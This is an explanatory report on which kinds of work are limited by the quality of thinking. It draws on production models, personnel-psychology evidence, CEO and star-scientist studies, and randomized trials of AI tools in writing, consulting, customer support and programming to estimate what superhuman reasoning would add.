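# Which kinds of work are limited by the quality of thinking, and what superhuman reasoning would be worth

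## What does it mean for thinking to be the bottleneck?

In the study of production, a bottleneck is the input that limits output. A bakery with one oven and ten bakers sells no more bread after it hires an eleventh baker, because the oven is the bottleneck. Thinking can be a bottleneck too. Somebody has to work out what is wrong with the patient, which product to build, or which offer to accept, and when that thinking is poor, the work that follows suffers. In other work the thinking is already good enough, and output is held up by missing signatures, too few workers, or concrete that has yet to set. Economists want to tell these cases apart because AI systems keep getting better at reasoning, and the value of that improvement depends on how much work is limited by the quality of reasoning.

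The question took its present form in October 2024, in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what very capable AI could do for the world. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrowed a phrase from economics. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding one more worker or machine while everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it is out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei proposed thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

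His phrase combines improvements in quality, quantity and speed. The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person. A given job may need only one of these improvements. A payroll office with a backlog could use the extra copies but doesn't need a laureate's insight.

### Four limits and a test

Four things account for most of what holds work up. The first is the quality of thinking, meaning how good the reasoning and judgement are, as distinct from how much of it people do or how fast. For example, a mechanic may be unable to work out why a car stalls every few days, even though the part that would fix it is on the shelf and takes twenty minutes to fit.

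Coordination is the work of getting several people to share information, agree, review and hand over. Six owners of an apartment building may all know that the roof needs replacing and have a roofer ready, yet still take a year to collect six signatures. Volume is the amount of work of a known kind, such as four thousand paper forms that a clerk has to type into a database. Physical and waiting limits come from materials, machines, experiments, legal waiting periods or the passage of time. For example, bread dough needs time to rise however much the baker knows.

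Amodei's list of limits on intelligence overlaps with these. He names the speed of the outside world, the need for data, constraints from humans, physical laws, and "intrinsic complexity", meaning chaotic systems that nobody, however intelligent, could predict much further ahead than we can now. He leaves out volume, presumably because he assumes there will be millions of copies of the AI to handle it.

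An input is the bottleneck if improving it alone raises finished output. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast has not raised finished output if the extra drafts wait for a partner's review.

Quality and volume both involve people doing the work, so each needs its own version of the test. The volume test adds more people of the same ability, while the quality test keeps the number of people the same and swaps in better ones. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) builds a theory on the observation that the two are not interchangeable: two mediocre copywriters, chefs or quarterbacks do not add up to one good one. Extra attempts can sometimes make up for some missing talent, as when two mediocre copywriters produce two slogans and trying both on customers is cheap.

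Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists have not come to understand the world faster by anything like that ratio. Arithmetic was once a real constraint on their work, but after computers eased it, something else became the constraint almost immediately.

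That is also the main weakness of the test, because it limits the test to the short run. An input that fails the test over one year can pass it over twenty. Amodei expects other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of them later, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on live animals.

### A project that takes ten days

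Suppose a company needs ten working days to bring out a product. It spends two days on analysis (studying the market and picking a design), five waiting for managers to decide, and three on production.

If the analysis were instant, the project would take eight days instead of ten, a saving of 20%. The company could then finish at most 25% more projects a year, since 10/8 is 1.25. Instant production would shorten the project to seven days and instant decisions would shorten it to five, so coordination delays this project the most.

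Suppose instead that the analysis still takes two days but is better, and it picks a design that sells twice as much at the same cost. The project still takes ten days but now yields double the value. To match that through speed alone, the company would have to cut the project to five days, either by eliminating the wait for decisions or by making analysis and production both instant. The analysis takes a fifth of the project's time, but far more than a fifth of the project's value depends on doing it well.

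According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, someone proposed a small change to the way Microsoft's search engine, Bing, displayed its ads. The change needed only a few days of one engineer's time, but it sat undone for months. When the company finally tested it on users, revenue rose by 12%, over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The size of that gain depended almost entirely on the choice of idea. Still, this is about as extreme as such cases get, and the company discovered the idea's value through an inexpensive experiment rather than by reasoning. The chapter's lesson is that people find it hard to judge what an idea is worth, which leaves open whether a better thinker would have picked this one out beforehand.

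The share of time spent on one part of a job therefore shows how much sooner the job would end if that part took no time. It can badly understate, or else overstate, how much the result depends on the quality of that part. For example, an accountant may spend most of the week reasoning through tax returns that any competent colleague would complete in the same way, so better thinking would add almost nothing.

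### Production as a set of tasks

Economists make these ideas exact by treating production as a set of tasks whose outputs combine into one finished product. The usual formula goes by the name of constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use it to study how automation affects growth. For a list of separate tasks it reads:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

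Here Y is finished output, Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, and α_i is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to one. The formula raises each task's amount to a power, takes the weighted sum, then undoes the power, which gives a kind of average. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and it determines which kind of average the formula gives.

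Take two equally important tasks, each starting at 1, so that output is also 1. Then improve only one of them.

| σ | Kind of average | Output if one task doubles | Output if it rises tenfold | Output if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Arithmetic mean | 1.5 | 5.5 | No ceiling |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 1.41 | 3.16 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.3 | Between harmonic mean and minimum | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
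| 0 | Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is like left and right shoes. Ten left shoes and seven right ones make seven pairs, and adding a thousand left shoes makes no more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a firm's workflow in this strict way, as a sequence of steps that each depend on the others.

The rows for 0.5 and 0.3 show milder versions of the same effect. When σ is below 1, the power in the formula is negative, so abundant tasks add almost nothing to the sum and scarce tasks dominate it. Every task is then essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task. Economists call this weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a talk on his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives as examples the supply chains that failed during Covid-19 and the ASML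 machines that make computer chips.

The ten-day project follows this formula with σ = 0.5. Its total time is the sum of the times its parts take, so its overall speed is the harmonic mean of the parts' speeds, weighted by their shares of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's Law. Some papers, including Benjamin Jones's, write the exponent as θ = (σ−1)/σ, so their θ = −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. The rest of this report uses only σ.

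Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on a large literature that estimates how easily machines replace workers. A survey of those estimates puts the average at 0.3, and recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits on σ, because firms can also move a task from people to machines, which makes people and machines look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The argument is reasonable, but the estimates concern machines and workers in general, and none of them measures how easily better judgement makes up for a shortage of something else.

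The second piece of evidence is cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to a group of tasks. It indicates how much a small improvement in those tasks adds to output. If computers earn 3% of income, for example, a 1% gain in computing adds roughly 0.03% to output. With σ below 1, a task that gets very cheap also takes up a smaller share of spending, so each further gain adds less to output. Computers fit this pattern. Their share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds some 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s.

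Cost shares are a better measure than time shares because they give two days of an expensive analyst's work more weight than two days of a clerk's. But they measure what firms pay for the thinking available today. They don't directly measure what a firm would gain from thinking better than any it can currently buy.

### When quality multiplies

Kremer's theory gets closer to that. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because NASA launched it on a day cold enough to make its O-rings, rubber seals among thousands of other components, malfunction. Kremer describes production as n tasks and gives each worker a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time. Leaving capital aside, the qualities multiply:

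$$y = nB \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. With ten tasks at 0.95 each, the product keeps about 60% of its value. At 0.99 each it keeps 90%. One worker at 0.5 among nine at 0.95 drags it down to 32%. Each worker's quality scales the value of everybody else's work, so an improvement in one task is worth most where people already do the other tasks well. Kremer uses this to explain why firms tend to hire people of similar skill, and why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones.

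The ten-day project works the same way, because a better design doubles the value of three days of production and five days of waiting. But in Kremer's formula q stops at 1, when nobody makes a mistake, and better reasoning can't improve on that. Choosing a design has no such obvious limit, because a design can always turn out better than the best one anybody had thought of. So the value of superhuman reasoning, meaning reasoning of higher quality than the best people's, depends partly on whether a task is about avoiding errors or finding something better.

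*Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, takes up Amodei's question by writing output as Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I), where K is capital, L is labour, I is intelligence and A is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Inside F, intelligence is one input among several, and weak links limit its effect if σ is low. Inside A, it raises what all the inputs together produce. Making the two days of analysis instant is a gain through F, and picking the better design is a gain through A. I suspect that people who disagree about the value of better reasoning often have different terms of this formula in mind.

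*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model, in which the qualities of tasks multiply, to AI. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. The paper concludes that the average share of a job's tasks that AI can handle is a poor guide to AI's effects, and that the structure of the bottlenecks matters more.

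Benjamin Jones builds his model of research around two dimensions of AI progress, breadth (the share of tasks AI can do) and depth (how well it does them). When tasks are weak links, more depth on a few of them soon adds little to output, and further gains need breadth, because the remaining tasks still hold output back. But some tasks may not be weak links. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, without which growth slows, from supplementary work, which an economy can leave to people without slowing growth.

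Computers are the standard example of great depth with limited breadth. A desktop machine today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but as Charles Jones observes, nobody is 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and those decisions are themselves thinking. They may limit output because good judgement is rare, or only because the people who exercise it have limited time. Comparing better and worse thinkers at the same job would show which.

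## How much more does a better thinker produce?

Psychologists have compared people in the same job since the early twentieth century, mostly to help employers decide whom to hire. In some jobs they could count what each worker produced. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (1990), Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch used such counts to test whether workers' output differs more in complex jobs, meaning those that require workers to process more information.

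They measured the spread as the standard deviation of output, roughly the typical distance between a worker and the average, expressed as a percentage of average output. It was about 19% in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Sales jobs, which they analyzed separately, varied considerably more. Daniel and Todd's review of research on performance, *How much does performance differ between people?*, gives mail carriers, cooks and physicians as examples of the three levels.

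In the simpler jobs, output roughly follows a bell curve, so about one worker in six is at least one standard deviation above average. If the average mail carrier delivers 1,000 letters, about one in six delivers 1,190 or more. Output in the complex jobs does not follow a bell curve, so we can't infer that one worker in six produces at least 48% more than average.

Hunter and colleagues lowered the raw figures to correct for good and bad weeks, which make one week's count exaggerate the lasting differences between people. They also raised the figures because employers turn away some of the weakest applicants, so the people they hire vary less than those who apply. The percentages therefore describe all applicants, including those who weren't hired.

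The differences are also large in dollar terms. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated that the standard deviation of the value of workers' output is at least 40% of the average salary for the job. By that estimate, in a job with an average salary of $40,000, the output of a worker one standard deviation above average is worth at least $16,000 more a year than the average worker's.

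A rising spread is what we would expect if the quality of thinking matters more in complex jobs. But a count measures only volume, and a physician who sees 148 patients while a colleague sees 100 may reason better or may only work faster. A count also misses the value of a correct diagnosis that spares a patient an operation, because that diagnosis doesn't raise the number of patients seen. So the 48% could overstate or understate what better thinking is worth, and finding out which requires measuring thinking itself.

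### Test scores and performance

Psychologists most often measure thinking ability with a test of general mental ability, which is close to what IQ tests measure. They then calculate the test's validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance. A validity of 0.5 means that people who score one standard deviation above average are, on average, half a standard deviation better than average at the job.

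Schmidt and Hunter estimate the validity of these tests at 0.51 in jobs of medium complexity. The figure comes from a US Department of Labor study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Validity was 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs, 0.40 in semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 in unskilled jobs.

These are not raw correlations. Psychologists raise the raw figure to allow for two problems in the data.

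Most studies measure performance by asking supervisors to rate their staff, and these ratings are noisy. A rating's reliability is, roughly, how closely two ratings of the same person would agree. It averages 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for everybody else. Noise makes any real correlation with performance look weaker, so psychologists divide the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.21.

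The other problem is range restriction. Professional basketball players are nearly all tall, so height predicts performance less well among them than it would among the general public. In the same way, a firm that has turned away low scorers will find only a weak link between scores and performance among the people it kept. The correction for this gets larger as the spread of scores among employees gets smaller relative to the spread among applicants.

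Psychologists disagree about this second correction. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why they had cut the estimate from 0.51 to 0.31 the year before. Researchers can calculate the ratio only in studies that test applicants and follow them after hiring. About 80% of studies instead test existing employees, who were usually hired on some other basis. Earlier analysts applied the large correction from the follow-up studies to all studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that range restriction is usually small among existing employees, and that making no correction is better than making one with no sound basis.

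Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that nobody has shown that the two kinds of study differ much in range restriction. Firms tend to select on mental ability, directly or indirectly, and for ability tests the ratio averages around 0.7. At that ratio, the simplest version of the correction raises 0.31 to about 0.42. Oh and colleagues would estimate the missing applicant data from national norms, adjusted downwards, rather than assume there was no restriction.

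Another commentary, *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that the 0.31 figure pools jobs of every complexity, while the 0.51 figure applied to jobs of medium complexity. The dispute continues, and Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the revised ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*.

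The 0.51 comes from studies more than fifty years old, and the gap is smaller in newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. If Oh and colleagues are right about range restriction, and the ratio is 0.7 in these samples too, the corrected figure would be about 0.3, still well short of 0.51.

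One explanation for the decline, which Sackett and colleagues relay, is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors also rate people on how well they cooperate. If so, part of the decline comes from supervisors counting more things as performance, and good thinking may matter as much as ever to the thinking parts of a job.

### The gain from one standard deviation

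Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for what a firm gains from each person it hires on the basis of a test:

$$\text{extra output (\%)} = \text{validity} \times \text{spread of output (\%)} \times \text{test score}$$

Here the test score is expressed in standard deviations above the average applicant. Setting it to 1 gives the extra output expected from one standard deviation of measured ability.

| Estimate of validity | Simple job (spread 19%) | Medium job (spread 32%) | Complex job (spread 48%) |
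|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 estimate: 0.23–0.40, 0.51 and 0.58 | 4–8% | 16% | 28% |
| 2022 estimate: 0.31 in all jobs | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 2023 estimate: 0.22 in all jobs | 4% | 7% | 11% |

In the simple job the choice of estimate makes little difference, because workers don't vary much in output. In the complex job the gain is between 11% and 28%. The two lower rows use the same validity for every job, so if validity rises with complexity, they understate the gain in complex jobs.

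The calculation also takes the spread from output but the validity mostly from supervisors' ratings, so the result holds only if ability is related to both in the same way.

Only about one applicant in 740 has an ability score at least three standard deviations above average. If output rises linearly with ability, an applicant who scores exactly three standard deviations above average produces between 32% and 84% more in a complex job than the average applicant, depending on the estimate used.

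Mental ability is only one part of the quality of thinking. People also learn to think well about a particular subject, and tests of job knowledge have a validity of 0.40 in the revised figures, higher than that of ability tests. In the complex job, a worker one standard deviation higher in job knowledge would therefore produce about 19% more. This gain can't simply be added to the gain from ability, since able people also learn faster.

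### Small gaps and large sums

Some results differ between people by far more than this. The top 1% of cooks produce an estimated 3.7% of all cooks' output, whereas the top 1% of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the total value. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review, lists conditions that produce such gaps: people can sell the output many times over with no extra effort, the output has no ceiling, the work is complex, and success attracts more success.

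The standard economic account of these gaps is Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which starts from the fact that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. If one surgeon saves 10% more lives than the others, most patients would pay more than 10% extra for that surgeon. A surgeon can operate on only so many people, but a singer can record a song once and sell it to millions, which economists call joint consumption. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, Rosen held that most listeners could hardly tell the top performers from those just below them, even though the two groups' incomes differ substantially.

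Suppose two pianists record the same sonata and sell it at the same price. Most buyers find one recording slightly better, so its pianist sells a million copies and earns twenty times as much as the other, who sells fifty thousand. But if the more popular pianist had never recorded the sonata, most buyers would have bought the other version and enjoyed it nearly as much. A star's income can therefore be far greater than what the public would lose without the star.

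Rosen assumed that stars are at least somewhat better than their rivals, but not all economists of the arts accept that. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, notes that there is no agreement about how talent and success are related. Two decades earlier, he had argued that an artist can become a star without being more talented than others, because people enjoy following artists their friends already know.

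Chief executives make a useful comparison because their work consists largely of judgement. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a chief executive's talent raises a firm's value by a percentage. A firm of value S then chooses the level of talent T that gives the best result after pay:

$$\max_T \; S + S \times C \times T - W(T)$$

W(T) is the pay that a chief executive of talent T commands, and C is a constant that sets how much talent matters. Since the gain from talent is proportional to a firm's size, the largest firms gain most from the best people and outbid the others. For example, one firm might be worth $100 billion and another $10 billion, while one executive would raise either firm's value by 0.02% and another by 0.01%. The combined gain is $21 million if the better executive runs the larger firm, and $12 million if the two are swapped.

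Gabaix and Landier then used actual pay and firm sizes to work out how much talent differs at the top. Replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, but the best one earns over 500% more. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.016% is $16 million, so paying millions more for a slightly better chief executive can make sense.

The theory also fits how CEO pay has moved. Pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as did the market value of large American firms. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, and over the next two years firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

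The 0.016% depends on the assumption that firms pay for talent in a competitive market, because Gabaix and Landier inferred executives' judgement from their pay and didn't observe it directly. Other economists think that executives largely set their own pay because boards are weak, in which case pay would be a poor measure of talent. Cremers and Grinstein (2014) describe that debate as unsettled in *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?*

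Share prices can suggest a much larger effect. According to Marginal Revolution's *Why Top CEOs Earn Big Paychecks* (2024), the restaurant chain Chipotle lost about $5.5 billion in value on the day news broke that its chief executive, Brian Niccol, was leaving for Starbucks. Chipotle had paid him about $22.5 million the year before. A loss of $5.5 billion would be 0.016% of the value of a company worth about $34 trillion.

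But the two figures measure different things. When Niccol left, investors compared a CEO who knew Chipotle with a successor they knew less about, and some may have taken his departure as a sign of trouble ahead. Gabaix and Landier compare people at the very top of the profession, any of whom could do the job. Chipotle is also a single case, and people write about such cases because the numbers are striking.

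### What happens when a star scientist dies

Science offers better evidence, because researchers leave a long record of publications. Daniel and Todd describe an analysis by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists with long careers. The analysis treats the citations to each paper as the product of two numbers, one for the scientist, which stays the same throughout a career, and one for luck, which changes with every paper. The 99th-percentile value is 2.9 times the median for the scientist's number and 9.4 times the median for luck.

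For any single paper, then, luck matters more than who wrote it. Over a career luck averages out, and differences between scientists account for most of the variation in total citations. Sinatra and colleagues also found that a model with no differences in ability did not fit the data. But the personal number covers everything that stays with a scientist, including a good laboratory or a famous name, so a factor of 2.9 is probably too high for the quality of thinking alone.

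Another study that Daniel and Todd cite helps separate the two. Among participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with a maximum score of 42, each extra point is associated with 4.5% more citations in mathematics later on. The link was almost as strong among contestants from the same year who later took doctorates at the same university, and who therefore had similar resources, at least at the start of their careers.

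When an excellent thinker dies suddenly, most other things stay as they were, so the effect on output is close to a test for a bottleneck in reverse. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. That figure leaves out the papers the dead academics would have written.

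The pattern of decline suggests that collaborators lost a source of ideas. Of the 8,220 co-authors in an early version of the study, those whose research overlapped most with the star's suffered the sharpest declines, according to UC San Diego, where Graff Zivin worked. MIT News reports that projects already under way did not suffer, and that the decline appeared only several years later. Disruption alone would have caused an immediate decline. But the researchers chose their stars partly by how much funding they had, so some collaborators may also have lost access to money and contacts.

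*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field while outsiders published more. In the working-paper version, which covers 452 stars, outsiders' publications rose by 8.6% on average, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

So good scientists had been staying out of these fields while the star was alive. The star's death hurt collaborators but made room for others, so the collaborators' loss overstates the loss to science. A field's output can therefore be limited by who gets to work in it, as well as by how well its leading people think.

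### Beyond the best people

All of this evidence compares people with other people, so it is a weak basis for predicting what superhuman reasoning would add. Daniel and Todd warn against extending such patterns past the observed data, because quite different curves can fit the same observations.

If each standard deviation of ability adds 28% of average output, as in the table, someone three standard deviations above average produces 84% more than average. If the gains compound instead, so that each standard deviation multiplies output by 1.28, the same person produces 110% more. Noisy ratings of a few exceptional employees would hardly be enough to tell which rule is right. But at ten standard deviations, the first rule gives 3.8 times average output and the second gives almost twelve times.

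Ability ten standard deviations above average may not mean anything, because ability tests measure people relative to other people and nobody is that far from the average. Many jobs would also reach a limit on what reasoning can add well before that point, and people designed today's jobs around what people can do. A genius could improve little about a mail carrier's round, but might redesign the postal service.

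High pay for the best people also depends on scarcity. The best chief executive can run only one large company at a time, so companies bid against each other. If 250 companies could all have the best one, as they could with software, the pay premium of over 500% would disappear. The company that had employed the 250th-best would still gain 0.016% in value.

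## When AI helps with a task, does it improve the thinking or the speed?

Comparisons between people are limited because researchers can't give an average worker a better mind and see what changes. Since 2023 they have been able to do something similar by giving an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of workers, setting everyone the same kind of task and comparing the results. With enough workers, random assignment evens out the other differences between the two halves, so any remaining gap comes from the tool.

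People in these trials can trade time for quality. Someone who gets a first draft in a minute can finish early or spend the time saved improving the draft. If they improve it, quality goes up even though the tool only saved time. A good trial therefore measures both time and quality, or holds one of them fixed.

### Writing, customer support and consulting

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Before the second task, half of them got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded every text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used the chatbot.

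The control group took 27 minutes on average to finish the second task, and the ChatGPT group finished 11 minutes sooner. The ChatGPT group's grades were also 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. Extra effort can't explain the better grades, since they worked for less time. A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, with or without ChatGPT. Among them, those with ChatGPT had grades 0.33 standard deviations higher, a similar gain, but the difference was not statistically significant.

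ChatGPT did most of the thinking in the better texts. A third of the participants with access said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. About half said they had edited it, but they typically stopped within two minutes of pasting it in. Noy and Zhang also had the graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used it scored no higher.

The tool's benefit depended on how well people already wrote. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the second and saved about ten minutes. People with high grades also saved about ten minutes, but their grades stayed the same.

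These tasks suited a chatbot unusually well because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require participants to know about a particular company or get precise facts right.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents whose workplace gave them an AI assistant that suggested what to write to customers. Agents resolved more problems per hour. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled gained little. In their chats, less skilled agents also began to write more like the highly skilled ones.

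*Harnessing Abundance* (Kalman and Wan, 2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 creative and analytical tasks, such as generating ideas and dividing a market into segments, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. Below-average performers improved by 43% and top performers by 17%.

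The consultants also had to solve a business case that combined interview notes with figures in a spreadsheet. Those with GPT-4 were about a fifth less likely to reach the right answer, and those who had also been introduced to prompting did worse than those who had only the tool. Kalman and Wan think the consultants accepted a plausible answer and stopped checking it against the data.

GPT-4 raised the quality of thinking on one set of tasks and lowered it on another, at the same firm in the same year. The effect depended on whether the model or the consultant reasoned better about the task, and many consultants couldn't tell which did.

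Even on the tasks where GPT-4 helped, the consultants' ideas were individually better but more alike. The similarity matters little to a client who needs one decent slogan, but it may hurt a company that collects a hundred proposals hoping to find one exceptional idea, because a hundred similar proposals are worth little more than a few.

### Why novices gained most

When novices gain most from a tool, it probably supplied good practices that other people already knew. For example, an experienced support agent knows which setting usually causes a login failure, and an assistant trained on past chats can pass that knowledge on to a new agent. Better thinking raises the new agent's output, but only up to a level that the firm's best agents had already reached.

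When experts gain most from an AI tool, it is more likely that their judgement was scarce and the tool gave them more time to use it. A senior architect who no longer has to draw up door schedules can spend the afternoon on the design, but a trainee freed from the same chore has less to contribute to it. Kalman and Wan cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which the more skilled employees gained more in creativity.

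The larger gains for novices also have a mechanical cause. If people hand in what the tool wrote, everyone ends up near the tool's level, so people below that level improve and people above it save time at best. In Noy and Zhang's control group, scores on the first and second tasks had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. The grading scale also limits how much strong writers can improve, since someone who already has a 6 out of 7 can gain only one more point.

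The pattern depends on how good the tool is as well as on the kind of work. GPT-3.5 didn't raise the grades of strong writers, while the more capable GPT-4 raised the quality of the top consultants' work by 17%. The tasks and graders differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The early trials don't show that the best workers have little use for better thinking, because the tools tested mostly reasoned less well than those workers did.

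### Newer trials

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial of two AI tools in legal work. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both improved the overall quality of the work on most tasks.

The newest trial in customer service had more mixed results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of Alibaba's chat agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as other agents' customers did.

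The assistant therefore improved the conversations but didn't resolve more of the problems. The chats were mostly about refunds, returns and late deliveries, for which Alibaba has fairly standard procedures. If a rule determines whether the customer gets a refund, an agent who reasons better can explain the decision more clearly but can't change it.

The weakest agents gained most here too, but the top fifth got worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones stayed away from each chat longer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted a routine that already worked. Alibaba built it in 2023, so the result may not hold for newer models.

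In an early study of programming, Peng and colleagues found that developers finished a coding task 56% faster with an AI assistant. But the task was to write a very basic web server, for which a model has probably seen many examples. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied the effect of AI on ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

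The trial included 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The projects had strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed the code before the project accepted it. This kept quality roughly constant, so the trial measured almost only speed.

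Developers took 19% longer to finish the jobs when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, so people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them even when they have just done the work. Like Alibaba's best agents, the developers already knew their work well, which may be why the tools slowed them down.

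METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

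METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and METR had made that easier by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

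The quality of the work was no longer constant either. Some developers said that things like code quality and the amount of testing and documentation differed depending on whether they had AI, and a measure of time can't capture those differences.

### What usage records show

Records of how people use AI avoid the problem of finding volunteers to work without it, and they cover far more kinds of work than any trial. But researchers have to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI.

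Anthropic does this by having its model, Claude, read anonymized conversations between Claude and its users. For each conversation, Claude estimates how long a competent professional would have needed alone and how long the user took with Claude's help. The speed-up is the first time divided by the second, so a task that falls from an hour to ten minutes has a speed-up of 6. Claude also estimates how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's request, and judges whether the conversation succeeded.

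*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a million conversations from one week in November 2025. The speed-up was about 9-fold for requests that took a high-school education (12 years of schooling) to understand and about 12-fold for those that took a college degree (16 years). The success rate was 66% for college-level tasks and 70% for tasks below high-school level.

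Failures reduce the gain, but harder tasks still gain more. Multiplying each speed-up by the success rate gives about 8 for college-level tasks and about 6 for high-school tasks, even if we assume those succeed the full 70% of the time. Appel and colleagues found the same pattern after making similar adjustments.

The speed-ups measure only time, however. A speed-up of 12 means that a user and Claude did in fifteen minutes what would have taken a professional three hours, but the professional might have done it better. The closest thing in the data to a measure of quality is Claude's estimate of whether the user could have done the task alone. Claude judged that the user could have done so in 88% of all conversations and 82% of those about developing software. By that estimate, Claude supplied an ability the user lacked in only about one conversation in eight, and in the rest it mainly saved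 time.

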